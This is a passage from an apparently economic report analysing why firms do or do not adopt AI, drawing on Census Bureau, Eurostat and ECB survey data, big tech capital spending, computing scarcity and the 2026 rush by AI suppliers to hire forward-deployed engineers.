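From 17 November 2025 to 8 February 2026, the Census Bureau added a set of AI questions to its fortnightly survey, as it had once before, in the winter of 2023–24. One asked why a business had no plan to use AI in the next six months. According to the North Carolina Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*, the Bureau asked this question only if a business had said it wasn't planning to use AI. These businesses made up 56.2% of American firms, while 21.6% expected to use AI and 22.2% weren't sure.

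The reasons in the next table are from North Carolina, where rates of current and planned AI use are within about a point of the national rates. The percentages are from *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using AI* (Smith, 2026), and the last column again converts them into firms out of every 100. Businesses could choose more than one reason.

| Reason for not planning to use AI | Share of firms with no plans | Out of every 100 firms |
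|---|---|---|
| Not applicable to the business | 63% | 36 |
| Lack of knowledge about what AI can do | 22% | 12 |
| Privacy or security | 22% | 12 |
| Technology not mature enough | 13% | 7 |
| Too expensive | 7% | 4 |
| Lack of skilled staff | 6% | 3 |

The ranking was similar two years earlier, but the top answer had a larger lead. *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2024) reports that 80.9% of American firms with no plans to use AI called it inapplicable and 7.3% cited a lack of knowledge about it. Few mentioned skilled staff, data, cost or the law.

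*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that about 117,000 businesses replied to the Bureau's survey during the second set of questions, a response rate of around 10%. The Bureau weights the replies to match the mix of firms by size, sector and state, but weighting can't correct the results if the firms that replied differ from the rest in their interest in AI. Owners with no use for AI might be less likely to fill in a form about it, or more likely, since the form is shorter for non-users.

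### Why both can be true

The two agencies asked firms at different points in the decision. Eurostat asked firms that had considered AI but not adopted it. These firms had presumably seen some use for it, so they were likely to name specific obstacles. The Census Bureau asked every firm without plans to use AI, including those that had barely thought about it, so most were likely to answer that they didn't need it.

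If the 69 European firms in 100 that never considered AI gave the same answers as the North Carolina firms with no plans to use it, about 43 of them would say AI wasn't applicable. Adding the 2 that already call it useless makes 45, against at most about 27 that would cite a lack of expertise in any form. Europe would then look much like the United States. This is a rough estimate, and the true figure may be well below 45, because Eurostat leaves out firms with fewer than ten employees, which are the least likely to have a complicated use for AI, while the Census Bureau includes employers of every size. But it would have to fall below about 27 before expertise could be the more common answer.

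The questionnaires also offer different answers. Eurostat has one box for lack of relevant expertise, and the Census Bureau has separate boxes for not knowing what AI can do and for lacking skilled staff. A European manager who has no idea where to start would probably tick the expertise box, while an American in the same position would tick lack of knowledge. Between 22% and 28% of the North Carolina firms ticked at least one of the two American boxes, depending on how many ticked both. That is 12 to 16 of every 100 firms, compared with 8 in Europe.

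American firms report a lack of expertise at least as often as European ones. But most of the American complaints are about not knowing what AI is for, and only 3 in 100 American firms say they are short of skilled people. The European figure of 70% doesn't separate these two problems, so it is poor evidence for a shortage of LLM engineers in particular.

### Is "not applicable" a fact about the firm?

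Language models cannot do the main work of some firms, such as the barber shops, nail salons and dry cleaners that Bonney and colleagues mention. Differences in AI use between industries fit this too. In the second set of Census questions, 38% of firms in the information sector used AI, against 9% in construction and 8% in transport.

Still, barbers answer messages, order supplies and write the occasional advertisement. Among North Carolina businesses whose employees use generative AI, 88% report that staff use it for writing or editing, and nearly every firm has some writing or editing to do. Firms differ in how much help with it is worth. If AI saved a barber 20 minutes a week at $30 an hour, the saving would be about $43 a month, which would have to cover a subscription and the time spent learning the tool. Many barbers would reasonably decide not to bother, and the closest survey answer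 to "not worth the trouble" is "not applicable". In the rule for when a firm deploys, their V is positive but too small.

There are also signs that many of these firms don't know whether AI would be useful to them. Bonney and colleagues warn that some firms that lacked knowledge of AI may have answered that it wasn't applicable, and the change between the two sets of answers fits that warning. The share answering "not applicable" fell from 80.9% nationally to 63% in North Carolina, while the share citing lack of knowledge rose from 7.3% to 22%. Work such as barbering did not become more suited to AI in two years, but the tools improved and news about them spread. Some firms may have moved from thinking AI was irrelevant to them to realising that they didn't know.

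The new wording of the question could also explain the change, because businesses gave the 2023–24 answers when it still asked about producing goods or services. Ramp (2026) quotes the Bureau's finding that some respondents "did not see their business as a producer of goods or services" and so thought the question didn't concern them. Those firms may have ticked "not applicable" because of that phrase rather than because of AI. The figures also compare one state with the whole country, although the two track each other closely on other questions. So an unknown part of the 18-point fall has nothing to do with what firms know.

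Comparing similar firms in different countries gives better evidence. A firm with 250 employees has accounts, contracts, job applications and customer letters wherever it is, and AI can help with all of them. Across the EU, 55% of firms of that size use AI, but in Bulgaria only 26% do. Differences in industry could explain some of this gap, but hardly all of it. If applicability depended only on what a firm does, its country should matter much less.

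Some firms may also be wrong about whether they use AI. In North Carolina, 18.9% of businesses say they use AI, while 23.2% say their employees use it for work. So in some firms, employees have found a use for AI that the firm has not adopted, and the person who fills in the form may not count it.

Another survey can't show how much of the 63% is due to lack of knowledge, because firms can't report uses for AI that they don't know about. Researchers would have to show a random group of firms what AI could do for them and count how many changed their minds.

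If many did, it would support only the broad form of the expertise explanation. A plumbing company that has never thought of using AI to write its quotes needs an example from another plumbing company. It might need an engineer later, if it wanted quotes to come straight from its price list and job records, but doubling the number of engineers wouldn't help it think of the idea. The Census answers therefore leave a low V and the mapping problem, rather than a shortage of LLM engineers, as the two main candidate explanations for the smallest firms.

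### Why firms in Denmark and Finland complain the most

Firms cite lack of expertise as a reason for not using AI most often in countries where many firms use it. If lack of expertise kept firms from using AI, we would expect the reverse. Markeviciute reports that 15.4% of all firms with 50 to 249 employees cite it in Denmark, 14.6% in Germany and 14.0% in Finland, the three highest rates in the EU, where the average is 10.5%. Denmark and Finland also had the highest adoption rates in 2025, at 42% and 37.8%, according to *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (Cyprus Mail, 2025).

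The denominator is again part of the explanation. These are shares of all medium-sized firms, and a firm can cite an obstacle only if it has considered AI. Bulgaria, which has the third-lowest adoption rate in the EU, shows the effect at the low end. Among Bulgarian firms that have considered AI, 72.7% cite a lack of expertise, slightly more than the 70.3% for the EU. But only 4.9% of Bulgarian firms have considered AI, so just 3.6% of all Bulgarian firms cite a lack of expertise, less than half the EU rate.

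About 15% of medium-sized firms in the EU have considered AI but don't use it. In Denmark, firms that cite a lack of expertise already make up 15.4%, before counting those that gave only other reasons. So a larger share of Danish firms must have considered AI, and firms generally find out that they lack expertise by trying to use it.

Adoption may also cause the shortage. When 42% of firms in a small country use AI, they have hired or trained many of the people who understand it, and later adopters have to compete for the rest. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a study of Eurostat's data, Cette, Nicoletti and Vernerey (2026) found that all eight complaints became more common between 2021 and 2025 as AI spread, and that lack of expertise grew the most. They caution that wider use of AI may create skill shortages, which would show up in firms' answers.

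If Danish firms complain because more of them have looked, extra engineers would help those firms, but their complaints wouldn't show that Denmark is short of engineers. If they complain because earlier adopters hired the engineers, Denmark has something like Arrow and Capron's dynamic shortage, and pay for AI work there should have risen faster than pay for similar work. The answers firms gave Eurostat fit both explanations. They don't fit the idea that expertise explains why some countries use AI more than others, since the countries where firms complain most are among those that use it most.

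### What IT heads say

A shortage of LLM engineers should matter most to firms already building with AI, but Eurostat and the Census Bureau don't ask those firms about it in these questions. The trade publication CIO.com does, in its yearly survey of heads of IT. *What's holding back enterprise AI?* (2026) reports that 40% of them named lack of in-house talent as a challenge in carrying out their AI plans over the past 12 months, and no challenge was named more often.

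This is the clearest support for the expertise explanation among the three surveys, because the respondents have tried the work and know what stopped them. AJ Sunder, who runs IT and product development at the software company Responsive, told CIO.com that plenty of applicants know something about AI but few can build systems that are reliable at scale, and that telling the two groups apart is itself a problem. Andrew Ng described a similar shortage, but Sunder's company needs unusually deep skills because AI is part of what it sells.

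Others quoted in the article mean something else by talent. Anand Srinivasan of o9 Solutions, which sells planning software, says the most important gap is in rethinking how a company makes decisions. Ha Hoang, who heads IT at the data-security company Commvault, finds it hardest to hire people who combine security with knowledge of AI. Hoang also blames employers for insisting on years of experience or particular certificates when candidates have transferable skills. By Blank and Stigler's standard, those employers are asking for too much, not facing a shortage.

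A figure of 40% also means that 60% did not name talent, and IT heads see the part of the problem that is in their own department. Executives in the Stanford study of successful deployments, who see more of the reorganisation, mostly named change management, data and processes as the hardest things to fix. *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that small and medium-sized firms in a Eurobarometer survey for the European Commission named high costs as well as skill shortages as obstacles to wider use. Most of the surveyed firms that used AI described their use as limited and experimental.

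### What a stated reason can't establish

The people who answer these surveys don't always know the reason. When the Census Bureau tested its questions in 2023, some respondents worked in finance or accounting and weren't familiar with their company's technical plans or why it wasn't using AI. The form lets respondents answer "do not know" when asked whether the firm uses AI, but an accountant who ticks a reason for not using it is often guessing about a decision that someone else made or that the firm never made.

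Survey respondents may also prefer answers that reflect well on them. A manager who dropped an AI project can more comfortably blame the labour market or the law than admit a lack of interest, and an IT head who reports a talent shortage is also making a case for a larger budget. "Not applicable" sounds better than "we haven't looked into it". Nobody has measured how strong this tendency is in these surveys, but it probably inflates complaints about expertise in Europe and the share of US firms that say AI doesn't apply to them.

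Neither Eurostat's nor the Census Bureau's list of reasons includes the mapping problem. Eurostat's eight reasons are lack of expertise, cost, legal uncertainty, data protection, ethics, poor data, incompatible systems and lack of usefulness. The Census Bureau's list is a little longer and adds bias, immature technology and results that fell short of expectations. A firm with the mapping problem has to tick expertise, lack of knowledge or "not applicable", so the same problem could appear under different headings in Europe and the United States.

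Cost is hard to separate from expertise for a similar reason. Eurostat lets firms tick a box saying "the costs seem too high", and Cette and colleagues point out that these costs can include training staff and adapting the company's processes as well as buying software. For a customer-service assistant, nearly the whole cost is expert labour. A firm that can't afford a $15,000-a-month engineer could truthfully tick cost, expertise or both.

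A reason that many firms give may not be the binding constraint, because a survey answer doesn't show what would happen if the obstacle went away. What firms did when they adopted AI gives some evidence. In North Carolina, only 1% of the businesses that use AI had hired new staff, while 16% had trained their current staff for it, 16% had developed new ways of working, and 63% had changed nothing. This suggests that a firm which says it lacks expertise may need less of it than it thinks, at least for a first step. It doesn't prove that experts are unnecessary, because most of this use is light, and a firm that needed an expert and couldn't find one would not be among the users.

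Cette and colleagues also compared these complaints with actual AI use in 24 industries across 15 EU countries over four survey years, controlling for differences in AI use between countries, industries and years. Where more firms complained about obstacles, fewer used AI, but the link was modest. When complaints were one standard deviation more common, the share of firms without AI was 0.12 standard deviations higher.

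They then split the complaints into three groups: cost; worries about law, ethics and privacy; and what they call mismatch, which covers lack of expertise, poor data, incompatible systems and AI not being useful. In the surveys from 2021 to 2024, the first two were linked to lower AI use. In 2025, only mismatch was. They conclude that the binding constraint has moved from doubts about a new technology to the ability to use it productively.

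That result isn't strong evidence for the expertise explanation, because the mismatch group also includes lack of usefulness, the main rival explanation. When the researchers entered the four complaints separately, none had a statistically reliable effect, because industries with many complaints of one kind tend to have many of the others. So the data don't distinguish firms that lack engineers from firms that see no point in AI. Complaints and use are also linked by the survey's design, because a firm that starts using AI drops out of the group that Eurostat asks for reasons. To address such problems, the researchers predicted each country's complaints from those in other countries. The results stayed the same, but this method doesn't separate one kind of mismatch from another.

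Their more useful evidence on skills is the share of firms in each industry that employed computing specialists or trained their staff in computing before the AI boom, which doesn't depend on the reasons firms give. Industries with more of both clearly had more AI users later, and over the whole period this mattered about twice as much as the complaints did. The specialists were ordinary IT staff, since hardly anyone was an LLM engineer at the time, and industries that employ many of them also differ in other ways, such as doing more of their work on computers.

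Spending on management and organisation before the boom was also associated with more AI use. In 2025, for firms that use at least three kinds of AI, its effect was about twice that of computing skills (0.47 standard deviations against 0.24, the latter only weakly significant). If a shortage of engineers were the main brake, we would expect computing skills to have the larger effect.

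## How firms pay for AI, and whether money is short

A shortage of money could hold back deployment in two ways. Firms adopting AI may lack the cash or credit to pay for engineers, integration and training before the system earns anything. Or the companies that run the models may lack the money to build enough data centres, leaving even customers who can pay without the computing they want. Most of the evidence on the first comes from one survey of European firms, and most of the evidence on the second comes from the accounts of a few very large American companies.

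### The European Central Bank's survey

The European Central Bank (ECB) and the European Commission run a regular survey on firms' access to finance. Each round covers about 6,000 firms in 12 euro-area countries. A senior person at each firm, such as the general manager or finance director, answers, usually by telephone. In June 2025 the ECB added questions about investment in AI. In December 2025 it asked how much firms used AI and what held them back. It also ran an experiment, described in a later section, on what firms know about their competitors.

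*Adoption and investment in AI across the euro area*, by Ferrando, Lamboglia and colleagues, gives the fullest account. About 70% of firms used AI in December: 33% very infrequently or as an experiment, 31% moderately and 7% significantly (the intensive users). Eurostat's figure for the same year was 20%. Much of the gap is probably because the ECB counts a single pilot as use and gives more weight to firms with more employees.

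Among firms with 250 or more employees, 87% use AI, compared with about 60% of those with fewer than ten. But 7% to 8% of firms are intensive users in every size class. If money were the main brake on intensive use, large firms should be well ahead, because they have more cash and can borrow more easily. The same figures weaken the expertise explanation, since large firms also have IT departments. Large firms' older and more complicated systems may cancel out some of both advantages. Incompatible systems make up 23% of the reasons large firms give for not using AI more, compared with 17% for smaller firms.

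Firms up to five years old are about twice as likely as older ones to use AI intensively (15% against 7% to 9%). Young firms have had little time to build up profits and usually have less collateral for a bank loan, so this is also evidence against a shortage of money being the main brake. But these young firms make up only 3% of the sample, or about 150 firms, and may include many software companies.

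### Few firms name cost

The ECB asked the 4,614 firms that were not intensive users of AI to pick their two main reasons for not using it, or not using it more, from a list of six.

| Reason | Share |
|---|---|
| Lack of AI skills | 25% |
| Data, privacy or ethical concerns | 19% |
| Incompatibility with existing systems | 19% |
| AI is not useful for the firm | 16% |
| Distrust of AI results | 13% |
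| Costs exceed expected benefits | 9% |

These shares add up to 101% even though each firm could give two reasons, so they are probably shares of answers, not of firms. That would explain why another ECB team gets higher figures from the same survey. Chaloupka, Lalinský and Lopez-Garcia (2026), in *What separates firms that use AI intensively from firms that don't?*, report that 40% of firms cite a shortage of skills, 28% limited usefulness and 26% incompatible systems. If the average firm gave 1.6 reasons, 25% of answers would come from 40% of firms. The other two figures match less well, so the teams may have counted differently in other ways.

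Lack of skills ranks first in both versions, but not among firms that don't use AI. In *Adopting and investing in AI* (Ferrando, Lamboglia and colleagues, 2026), a shorter analysis of the same survey, 30% of those firms say AI isn't useful to them, while about 20% cite a lack of skills and about 20% cite incompatible systems.

Combining the two sets of figures gives a rough estimate for firms that use AI lightly or moderately. These make up about 64 of every 100 firms, and about 30 more don't use AI. If both groups gave the same number of reasons, and both papers counted them in the same way, a lack of skills makes up about 27% of the answers from the 64, and a lack of usefulness about 9%. So firms that don't use AI mostly doubt that it's worth it, while light and moderate users name a lack of skills about three times as often as a lack of usefulness.

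This is the best survey evidence so far that a lack of expertise keeps firms that already use AI from going further, because Eurostat doesn't ask those firms what stops them. It doesn't necessarily show a shortage of engineers, since "lack of AI skills" could mean that nobody can connect a model to the order system, or that the sales staff don't know what to type into a chatbot. A few days of training could fix the second problem.

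Firms owned by venture capital funds name a lack of skills most often, at 39%, followed by incompatible systems at 31%. Only 1% of their answers cite distrust of AI results. Their investors fund them to grow fast, so they come fairly close to the case of firms with capital but too little expertise. Their answers suggest that once money is available, skills become the most common complaint. But the sample includes few such firms, and they are likely to have more ambitious AI projects than a typical firm, which would require more skill whatever their finances.

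The 9% for cost counts firms that ticked "AI costs exceed expected benefits", meaning they don't think the project is worthwhile. For these firms, p × V is smaller than the costs in the deployment rule, and a loan wouldn't change that. The low figure therefore shows that few firms think AI costs more than it's worth. It doesn't show how many firms have a worthwhile project but can't pay for it, because those firms had no option to tick.

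### Firms with more finance use more AI

Ferrando and colleagues also tested whether a firm's sources of finance predict its use of AI, comparing firms of similar size in the same industry and country. The table gives the difference in AI use, in percentage points, between firms with and without each source. Subsidised loans are bank loans that a public body guarantees or makes cheaper. A dash means the difference was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

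| Source of finance | Uses AI, all firms | Uses AI, under 250 employees | Uses AI, large firms | Plans to invest in AI, all firms | Plans to invest in AI, large firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal funds | 8.7 | about 8 | 9.4 | 9.9 | 8.0 |
| Subsidised bank loans | 7.2 | about 8 | – | 7.2 | 8.7 |
| Ordinary bank loans | 5.4 | 4.6 | – | 4.3 | – |

Among large firms, current AI use is reliably linked with internal funds but not with either kind of loan. This makes sense, because large firms can usually pay for AI without borrowing from a bank.

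The links also vary by industry. In manufacturing and other industry, all three sources matter about equally, at 10 to 11 points each. Among hotels, restaurants and transport firms, only internal funds matter, at 20 points. In information technology and research, the source that matters is subsidised loans, at 13 points.

These differences are moderate. The gap in AI use is 33 points between the Netherlands and Italy, and 27 points between the largest and smallest firms. Access to money may explain part of those gaps, but the links in the table are too small for it to explain most of them.

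Finance may not have caused any of the differences in the table. The figures relate a firm's general sources of finance to its use of AI, but don't match particular loans to particular projects. A company may have borrowed to build a warehouse and paid for its chatbot subscriptions out of the office budget. Good managers may also produce both profits and AI projects, without the profits causing the projects.

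The effect could also run the other way. Ropele and Tagliabracci (2026), in *The economic impact of artificial intelligence*, matched a 2024 Bank of Italy survey of firms with at least 50 employees to the firms' accounts. They compared how adopters and non-adopters changed over time and found that adopting AI raised profitability. A more profitable firm has more internal funds, so some of the 8.7 points could be a result of using AI. Subsidised loans have a similar problem, since a firm may get one because it plans a digital project.

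In the Italian data, firm size was the strongest predictor of AI adoption. Ropele and Tagliabracci think this reflects larger firms' financial, managerial and organisational capacity, but size alone doesn't show how much each of these matters. A third of the firms also said AI wasn't important to their business, and another 27% didn't know or wouldn't say. More credit wouldn't have led most of the firms that saw AI as unimportant to adopt it.

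A firm may also have no bank loan because it has plenty of cash or because banks turned it down, so the lack of a loan doesn't show that it couldn't borrow. A better test would compare firms that banks refused with similar firms that got loans, ideally where the decision was close to random.

### Why a bank won't lend against know-how

Some firms are still likely to be short of money for AI, because an AI project gives a lender little to recover. If a firm borrows to buy a lathe and doesn't repay, the bank can take the lathe and sell it, but an AI project leaves little to sell. In the example of the support assistant, which took two engineers four months, the $120,000 went on working out what the system should do, connecting it to one company's data and testing it on that company's questions. Another company would pay almost nothing for the result, and when the engineers leave, they take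 some of the know-how with them.

Suppose a bank expects one loan in five to fail. It breaks even when

(1 − q) × (1 + r) + q × s = 1

where q is the chance of failure (here 0.2), r is the interest rate and s is the share of the loan that the bank recovers by selling the security. If the bank can recover 70% by selling a machine, it needs 7.5% interest to break even. If it recovers nothing, it needs 25%. In practice, a bank would probably refuse the loan before it charged 25%.

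Firms get round this by borrowing against something else, such as a building, or by paying out of profits. A small firm with rented offices and thin profits can do neither. A public guarantee can also help. Under the same formula, if the state promises to repay 70% of a failed loan, the break-even rate falls back to 7.5%, even though the project still leaves the lender nothing to sell. This may be why AI use is linked slightly more strongly to subsidised loans than to ordinary ones.

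Ferrando and colleagues make a similar point about the euro area. Firms there depend heavily on bank finance, which may not suit long-term investment in software and skills, and venture capital funds are small by American standards. Digital investment was about 13% of all investment in the euro area in 2025, against 27% in the United States. The researchers warn that financially weaker firms may be missing profitable AI projects. That is plausible, but the regressions can't show how many such firms there are, and the gap in digital investment has other possible causes, such as the size of the American software industry.

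### Intensive users draw on more sources of money

Few firms name cost as an obstacle, yet the firms that use AI most seem to need the most finance. According to Chaloupka and colleagues, 84% of intensive users have invested in AI, against 33% of moderate users. Some 99% of intensive users planned to invest in 2026, and they expected AI to make up about 20% of their total investment. Compared with lighter users of similar size and age in the same country and industry, they are more likely to combine several sources of finance, and bank loans matter more to them. In comparisons of users with non-users, a firm's own funds matter most.

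Chaloupka and colleagues attribute this to the kind of spending involved. A firm can pay for licences out of its monthly budget, but customised systems and new digital infrastructure need more money over a longer period. The earlier examples fit this explanation, since the French laboratory's small assistant needed far less money upfront than a full customer-service system would.

If that is right, the two findings don't conflict. Most firms use AI so lightly that they have never faced a large bill, and the ECB didn't ask the intensive users, who have faced one, what nearly stopped them. Cost could start as a minor complaint and become a serious one as firms use AI more. A firm that now blames a lack of skills might identify the right engineer and then find it couldn't pay the salary for six months without a return.

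But the link with finance may have little to do with AI. Intensive users are growing faster than moderate users. Among intensive users, the share that had recently added staff was 25 percentage points higher than the share that had cut staff, while the gap among moderate users was 2 points. Growing firms borrow for premises, stock and vehicles, and may use more AI because they are growing. Chaloupka and colleagues also count a source of finance as relevant even if the firm is only considering it, so their measure includes loans that firms never took.

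The ownership figures also suggest that a lack of money is not the main brake on intensive AI use, although the survey contains only about 50 listed firms. Companies listed on a stock exchange can raise money from shareholders, so if money were the main brake, we would expect them to use AI more intensively. Chaloupka and colleagues find that listed firms are more likely to use AI but no more likely to move from moderate to intensive use. Among intensive users, private owners plan to put 21% of their investment into AI, and listed or venture-backed firms 12%, according to the shorter analysis by Ferrando and colleagues, though 12% of a large budget can exceed 21% of a small one.

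### What suppliers are spending

A firm that uses a language model over the internet rents a small part of somebody else's data centre, so its supplier has to find the capital for the chips. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, adds up the capital spending of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta. The four spent over $210 billion between July and September 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, and expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion over the whole year. Fitzgerald thinks a trillion dollars is likely in 2027.

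By comparison, businesses worldwide spent $168 billion renting cloud infrastructure from all suppliers in the same three months, according to *AWS Vs. Microsoft Azure Vs. Google Cloud Q3 Earnings Face-Off* (Haranas, 2026). The two figures cover different things, since Amazon also builds warehouses and Meta builds mostly for its own services. But four companies are spending more on new capacity each quarter than all cloud customers pay for existing capacity, which is hard to reconcile with a shortage of capital.

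Data centres are also much better security than know-how. Google spent about 35% of its technical investment in the quarter on data centres, which have useful lives of 7 to 40 years, and about 65% on servers and network equipment, which have useful lives of six years. Another company could use any of these assets. Meta is paying only 20% of the expected $41 billion cost of two data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas. Outside investors are paying the rest, and Meta will rent the finished buildings. A furniture maker can't get investors to fund the reorganisation of its order process on similar terms.

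There are signs of strain. The four companies' combined free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and capital spending, fell from $209 billion in the year to September 2025 to $62 billion in the year to September 2026. In the latest quarter it was negative for Amazon, Google and Meta. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Amazon's yearly figure fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion. Google's parent company, Alphabet, has $1.08 trillion of commitments that stretch past 2031, according to *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026).

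Investors have begun to worry about this spending. Alphabet's shares fell by almost 13% in a day after its results and Amazon's by about 7%, though disappointing sales outside the cloud business contributed to both falls. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told analysts, "We can fund this plan." He was unlikely to say otherwise, but none of the four companies has cut its spending for lack of money, and Amazon and Google have announced larger budgets for 2027. Capital is not the limit for suppliers in late 2026, but it could become so within a year or two if investors lose patience.

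### Short of capacity, with money left over

Suppliers with plenty of money can still have too little computing to sell. Chips, buildings and electricity connections take time to obtain, and local opposition to new data centres can add to the delay. Extra money would mostly bid up the price of the same chips, so this shortage needs a different remedy.

Microsoft is the clearest example of a firm that had the money but couldn't get everything it wanted to buy. In July 2026 it expected capital spending of over $50 billion in the next quarter. It spent $45.2 billion, while revenue at Azure, its cloud business, rose 48%, Bishop (2026) reports in *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B*. Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, said that some of the capacity Microsoft had expected from other companies was late, and that demand still exceeded supply. Microsoft then cut its spending forecast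 for 2026 from $175 billion to $170 billion.

Suppliers have a reason to exaggerate demand, because shareholders want to hear that the new data centres will be used, but some of Hood's evidence is harder to dismiss. On Microsoft's earnings call of 29 July 2026, Hood cited high prices on the spot market, where buyers rent computing at short notice, and said that extra capacity brought in revenue within the same quarter. Hood also mentioned rising component prices. Directions on Microsoft (2026), a research firm that follows the company, notes that Hood did not estimate when the shortage might end.

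Computing is scarce, but whether this stops an ordinary firm from deploying AI depends on how much computing the firm needs. The support assistant in the earlier example uses 50 million tokens a month, or 600 million a year. Microsoft reports that the number of customers using tokens at a rate of a trillion a year has quadrupled. Each of them uses as many tokens as nearly 1,700 such assistants. If scarcity doubled the price of tokens, the assistant's monthly fees would rise from $50 to $100, while the labour to build and run it would still cost $12,500.

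A 50% price rise would matter to heavy users of agents. For a firm that runs 10,000 agent tasks a month, it would add $21,500 to the monthly fees estimated earlier, which is more than an engineer costs. Some of those firms would cut back, and others would change models. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, says the company's own small coding model does the most common Excel tasks about as well as a leading OpenAI model at a much lower cost. The number of customers building with models from more than one provider has grown fivefold since the start of the year. Firms have other reasons for doing that, such as not wanting to depend on one supplier, but it gives them a way to avoid high prices, whereas firms short of skilled staff have no similar way around that shortage.

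### Whether fees put customers off

In 2026 Microsoft began charging for usage of some AI products on top of its per-employee fee. The usage charges started in June for GitHub Copilot, its coding assistant, and in July for Cowork, an office agent that carries out multi-step tasks. If fees were holding customers back, the effect should have been easier to see after these changes.

Millward (2026) reports in *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* that the number of Copilot customers paying by use rose by more than 75% between July and September, and that the use of credits for GitHub's agent features more than doubled. Both grew from a low base because the charges were new. The figures also leave out customers who looked at the price and never started, and total use can rise while some firms ration it. Still, with growth this fast, price doesn't look like the main obstacle.

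Microsoft's office assistant had 30 million paid seats by July, up from 20 million a quarter earlier, but that is only about 7% of the more than 450 million people whose employers pay for Microsoft 365, the package that includes Word and Excel. The list price is $30 a month per user, but Directions on Microsoft reports that many customers get 20% to 40% off, so they pay $18 to $24.

Microsoft is short of computing to rent out, yet it discounts an office assistant that runs on the same kind of computers. Companies don't usually discount what they can't supply, so this suggests that buyers' doubts limit sales of office assistants more than a shortage of computing does. The inference isn't certain, because bulk buyers always get discounts and Microsoft may want to win customers before its rivals do. At $18 to $24 a month, an assistant that saved an office worker one hour a month would usually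 pay for itself, so a firm that declines either doubts that it will save the hour or doesn't expect staff to use it.

Renting AI has moved its largest capital cost from most firms to companies that can bear it. Customers still have to pay in advance for engineering, training and reorganisation, which banks are least willing to lend against. Suppliers have begun to put money into the engineering too, by employing people to do it inside their customers' organisations.

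## The rush to hire engineers who install AI at customers

A forward-deployed engineer is employed by a supplier but builds and installs software inside a customer's organisation. The job covers most of the stages the French laboratory went through, from choosing the task to fixing wrong answers. Between May and July 2026, four of the largest AI suppliers committed about $9 billion to these engineers. If people who can deploy AI are scarcer than money, the shortage should be visible in the engineers' pay, in vacancies and in what suppliers do to find staff.

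### From Palantir to the AI companies

The job is older than language models. Palantir, an American company that sells data-analysis software, made it well known by sending engineers to work alongside government and military clients. Large customers wanted software that fitted their operations, so engineers had to adapt it for them. *Forward-deployed Job Titles* (Hollands, 2026) explains that these engineers had been solutions and integration engineers, a low-status job in most software companies, until Palantir gave them the new title in 2011.

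Other companies adopted the idea slowly at first, then quickly. IT Brew's *Will 2026 be the year of the forward-deployed engineer?* (2025) cites data from Lightcast, which collects job advertisements, showing that Palantir advertised the most forward-deployed engineering jobs between 2010 and 2025, followed by the consultancy PwC and the software company Salesforce. Deepak Anchala, who runs the start-up Adopt AI, told IT Brew that customers can't use AI products until these engineers customise them. Aaron Zelinger, a former Palantir engineer who now runs a software company, suspected that some start-ups were copying Palantir whether or not it suited their business.

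### What the suppliers committed

Anthropic, which makes Claude, moved first, announcing a joint venture with the investment firms Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman and Goldman Sachs in *Building a new enterprise AI services company* (2026). The venture is meant to serve mid-sized firms such as community banks, manufacturers and regional health systems, which Anthropic believes lack the people to build and run AI systems themselves. The announcement doesn't include a sum, but *The $10B FDE Boom* (Tunguz, 2026) puts it at $1.5 billion, including $300 million each from Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman. In July the venture took the name "Ode with Anthropic". It had about 100 engineers at the time, according to MarketScale.

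A week after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI (2026) launched the OpenAI Deployment Company, which it controls and owns jointly with 19 investment firms and consultancies. The company started with more than $4 billion and an agreement to buy Tomoro, a consultancy with about 150 engineers and deployment specialists. It later agreed to buy Northslope, whose founders came from Palantir. Axios' *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope* reports that the Northslope purchase brings the company's staff of forward-deployed engineers to several hundred.

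Amazon and Microsoft followed. Amazon put $1 billion into a new organisation within its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Teams of five or six engineers will spend about 45 days with each customer, according to Quartz (2026). Microsoft announced a $2.5 billion unit called Frontier Company, with 6,000 "industry and engineering experts".

| Supplier | Announced in 2026 | Money | People | Where the people come from |
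|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and partners | 4 May | $1.5 billion | About 100 in July | A services firm bought in May, plus Anthropic staff |
| OpenAI and partners | 11 May | Over $4 billion | About 150, later hundreds | Two services firms |
| Amazon | 30 June | $1 billion | Thousands | Internal moves and new hires |
| Microsoft | 2 July | $2.5 billion | 6,000 | Largely existing consulting units |

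Tunguz adds $750 million that Google Cloud has promised to its partners, for a total of $9.75 billion, and calls this a quarter of the annual labour cost of Accenture, the largest of the consultancies. The figure in his footnote is 21%. The comparison is also loose because Accenture's cost is for one year, while the suppliers haven't given a period for most of their commitments.

Much of this money pays for engineers who were already doing the work. When OpenAI bought Tomoro and Anthropic's venture bought Fractional AI, the engineers changed employers, but their number stayed the same. Fractional AI had spent 11 months as an OpenAI partner. Foley (2026) writes in *Microsoft Launches Its Own Forward Deployed Engineering Unit, the 'Frontier Company'* that Microsoft's unit looks like a reworked version of its existing consulting groups. Foley could not establish whether the $2.5 billion was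 new money. Four days after the launch, Microsoft announced about 4,800 job cuts, many of them in commercial sales.

Still, buying a whole company to get its staff is an expensive way to recruit, and suppliers probably wouldn't do it if they could quickly hire the same people through advertisements. The purchases therefore suggest that hiring is difficult, at least when suppliers want experienced teams that are ready to start.

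### Big percentages from small numbers

All the published counts of job advertisements for forward-deployed engineers show very fast growth, but they measure different things over different periods, and most omit the starting number.

Exponent's *What Is a Forward Deployed Engineer?* (2026) gives the most useful figures, which Business Insider obtained from the job site Indeed. Fore's *One of the fastest-growing jobs in Silicon Valley* (2026) uses Lightcast's data. LinkUp's *Inside the AI Revolution* uses the company's own index of job advertisements, and Artificial Intelligencer's *The secret weapon in enterprise AI* quotes a LinkedIn report.

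| Who counted | Period | Growth | Numbers behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indeed | April 2025 to April 2026 | 729% | From 643 postings to 5,330 |
| Lightcast | January to August 2026, against a year earlier | Over 1,000% | Not given |
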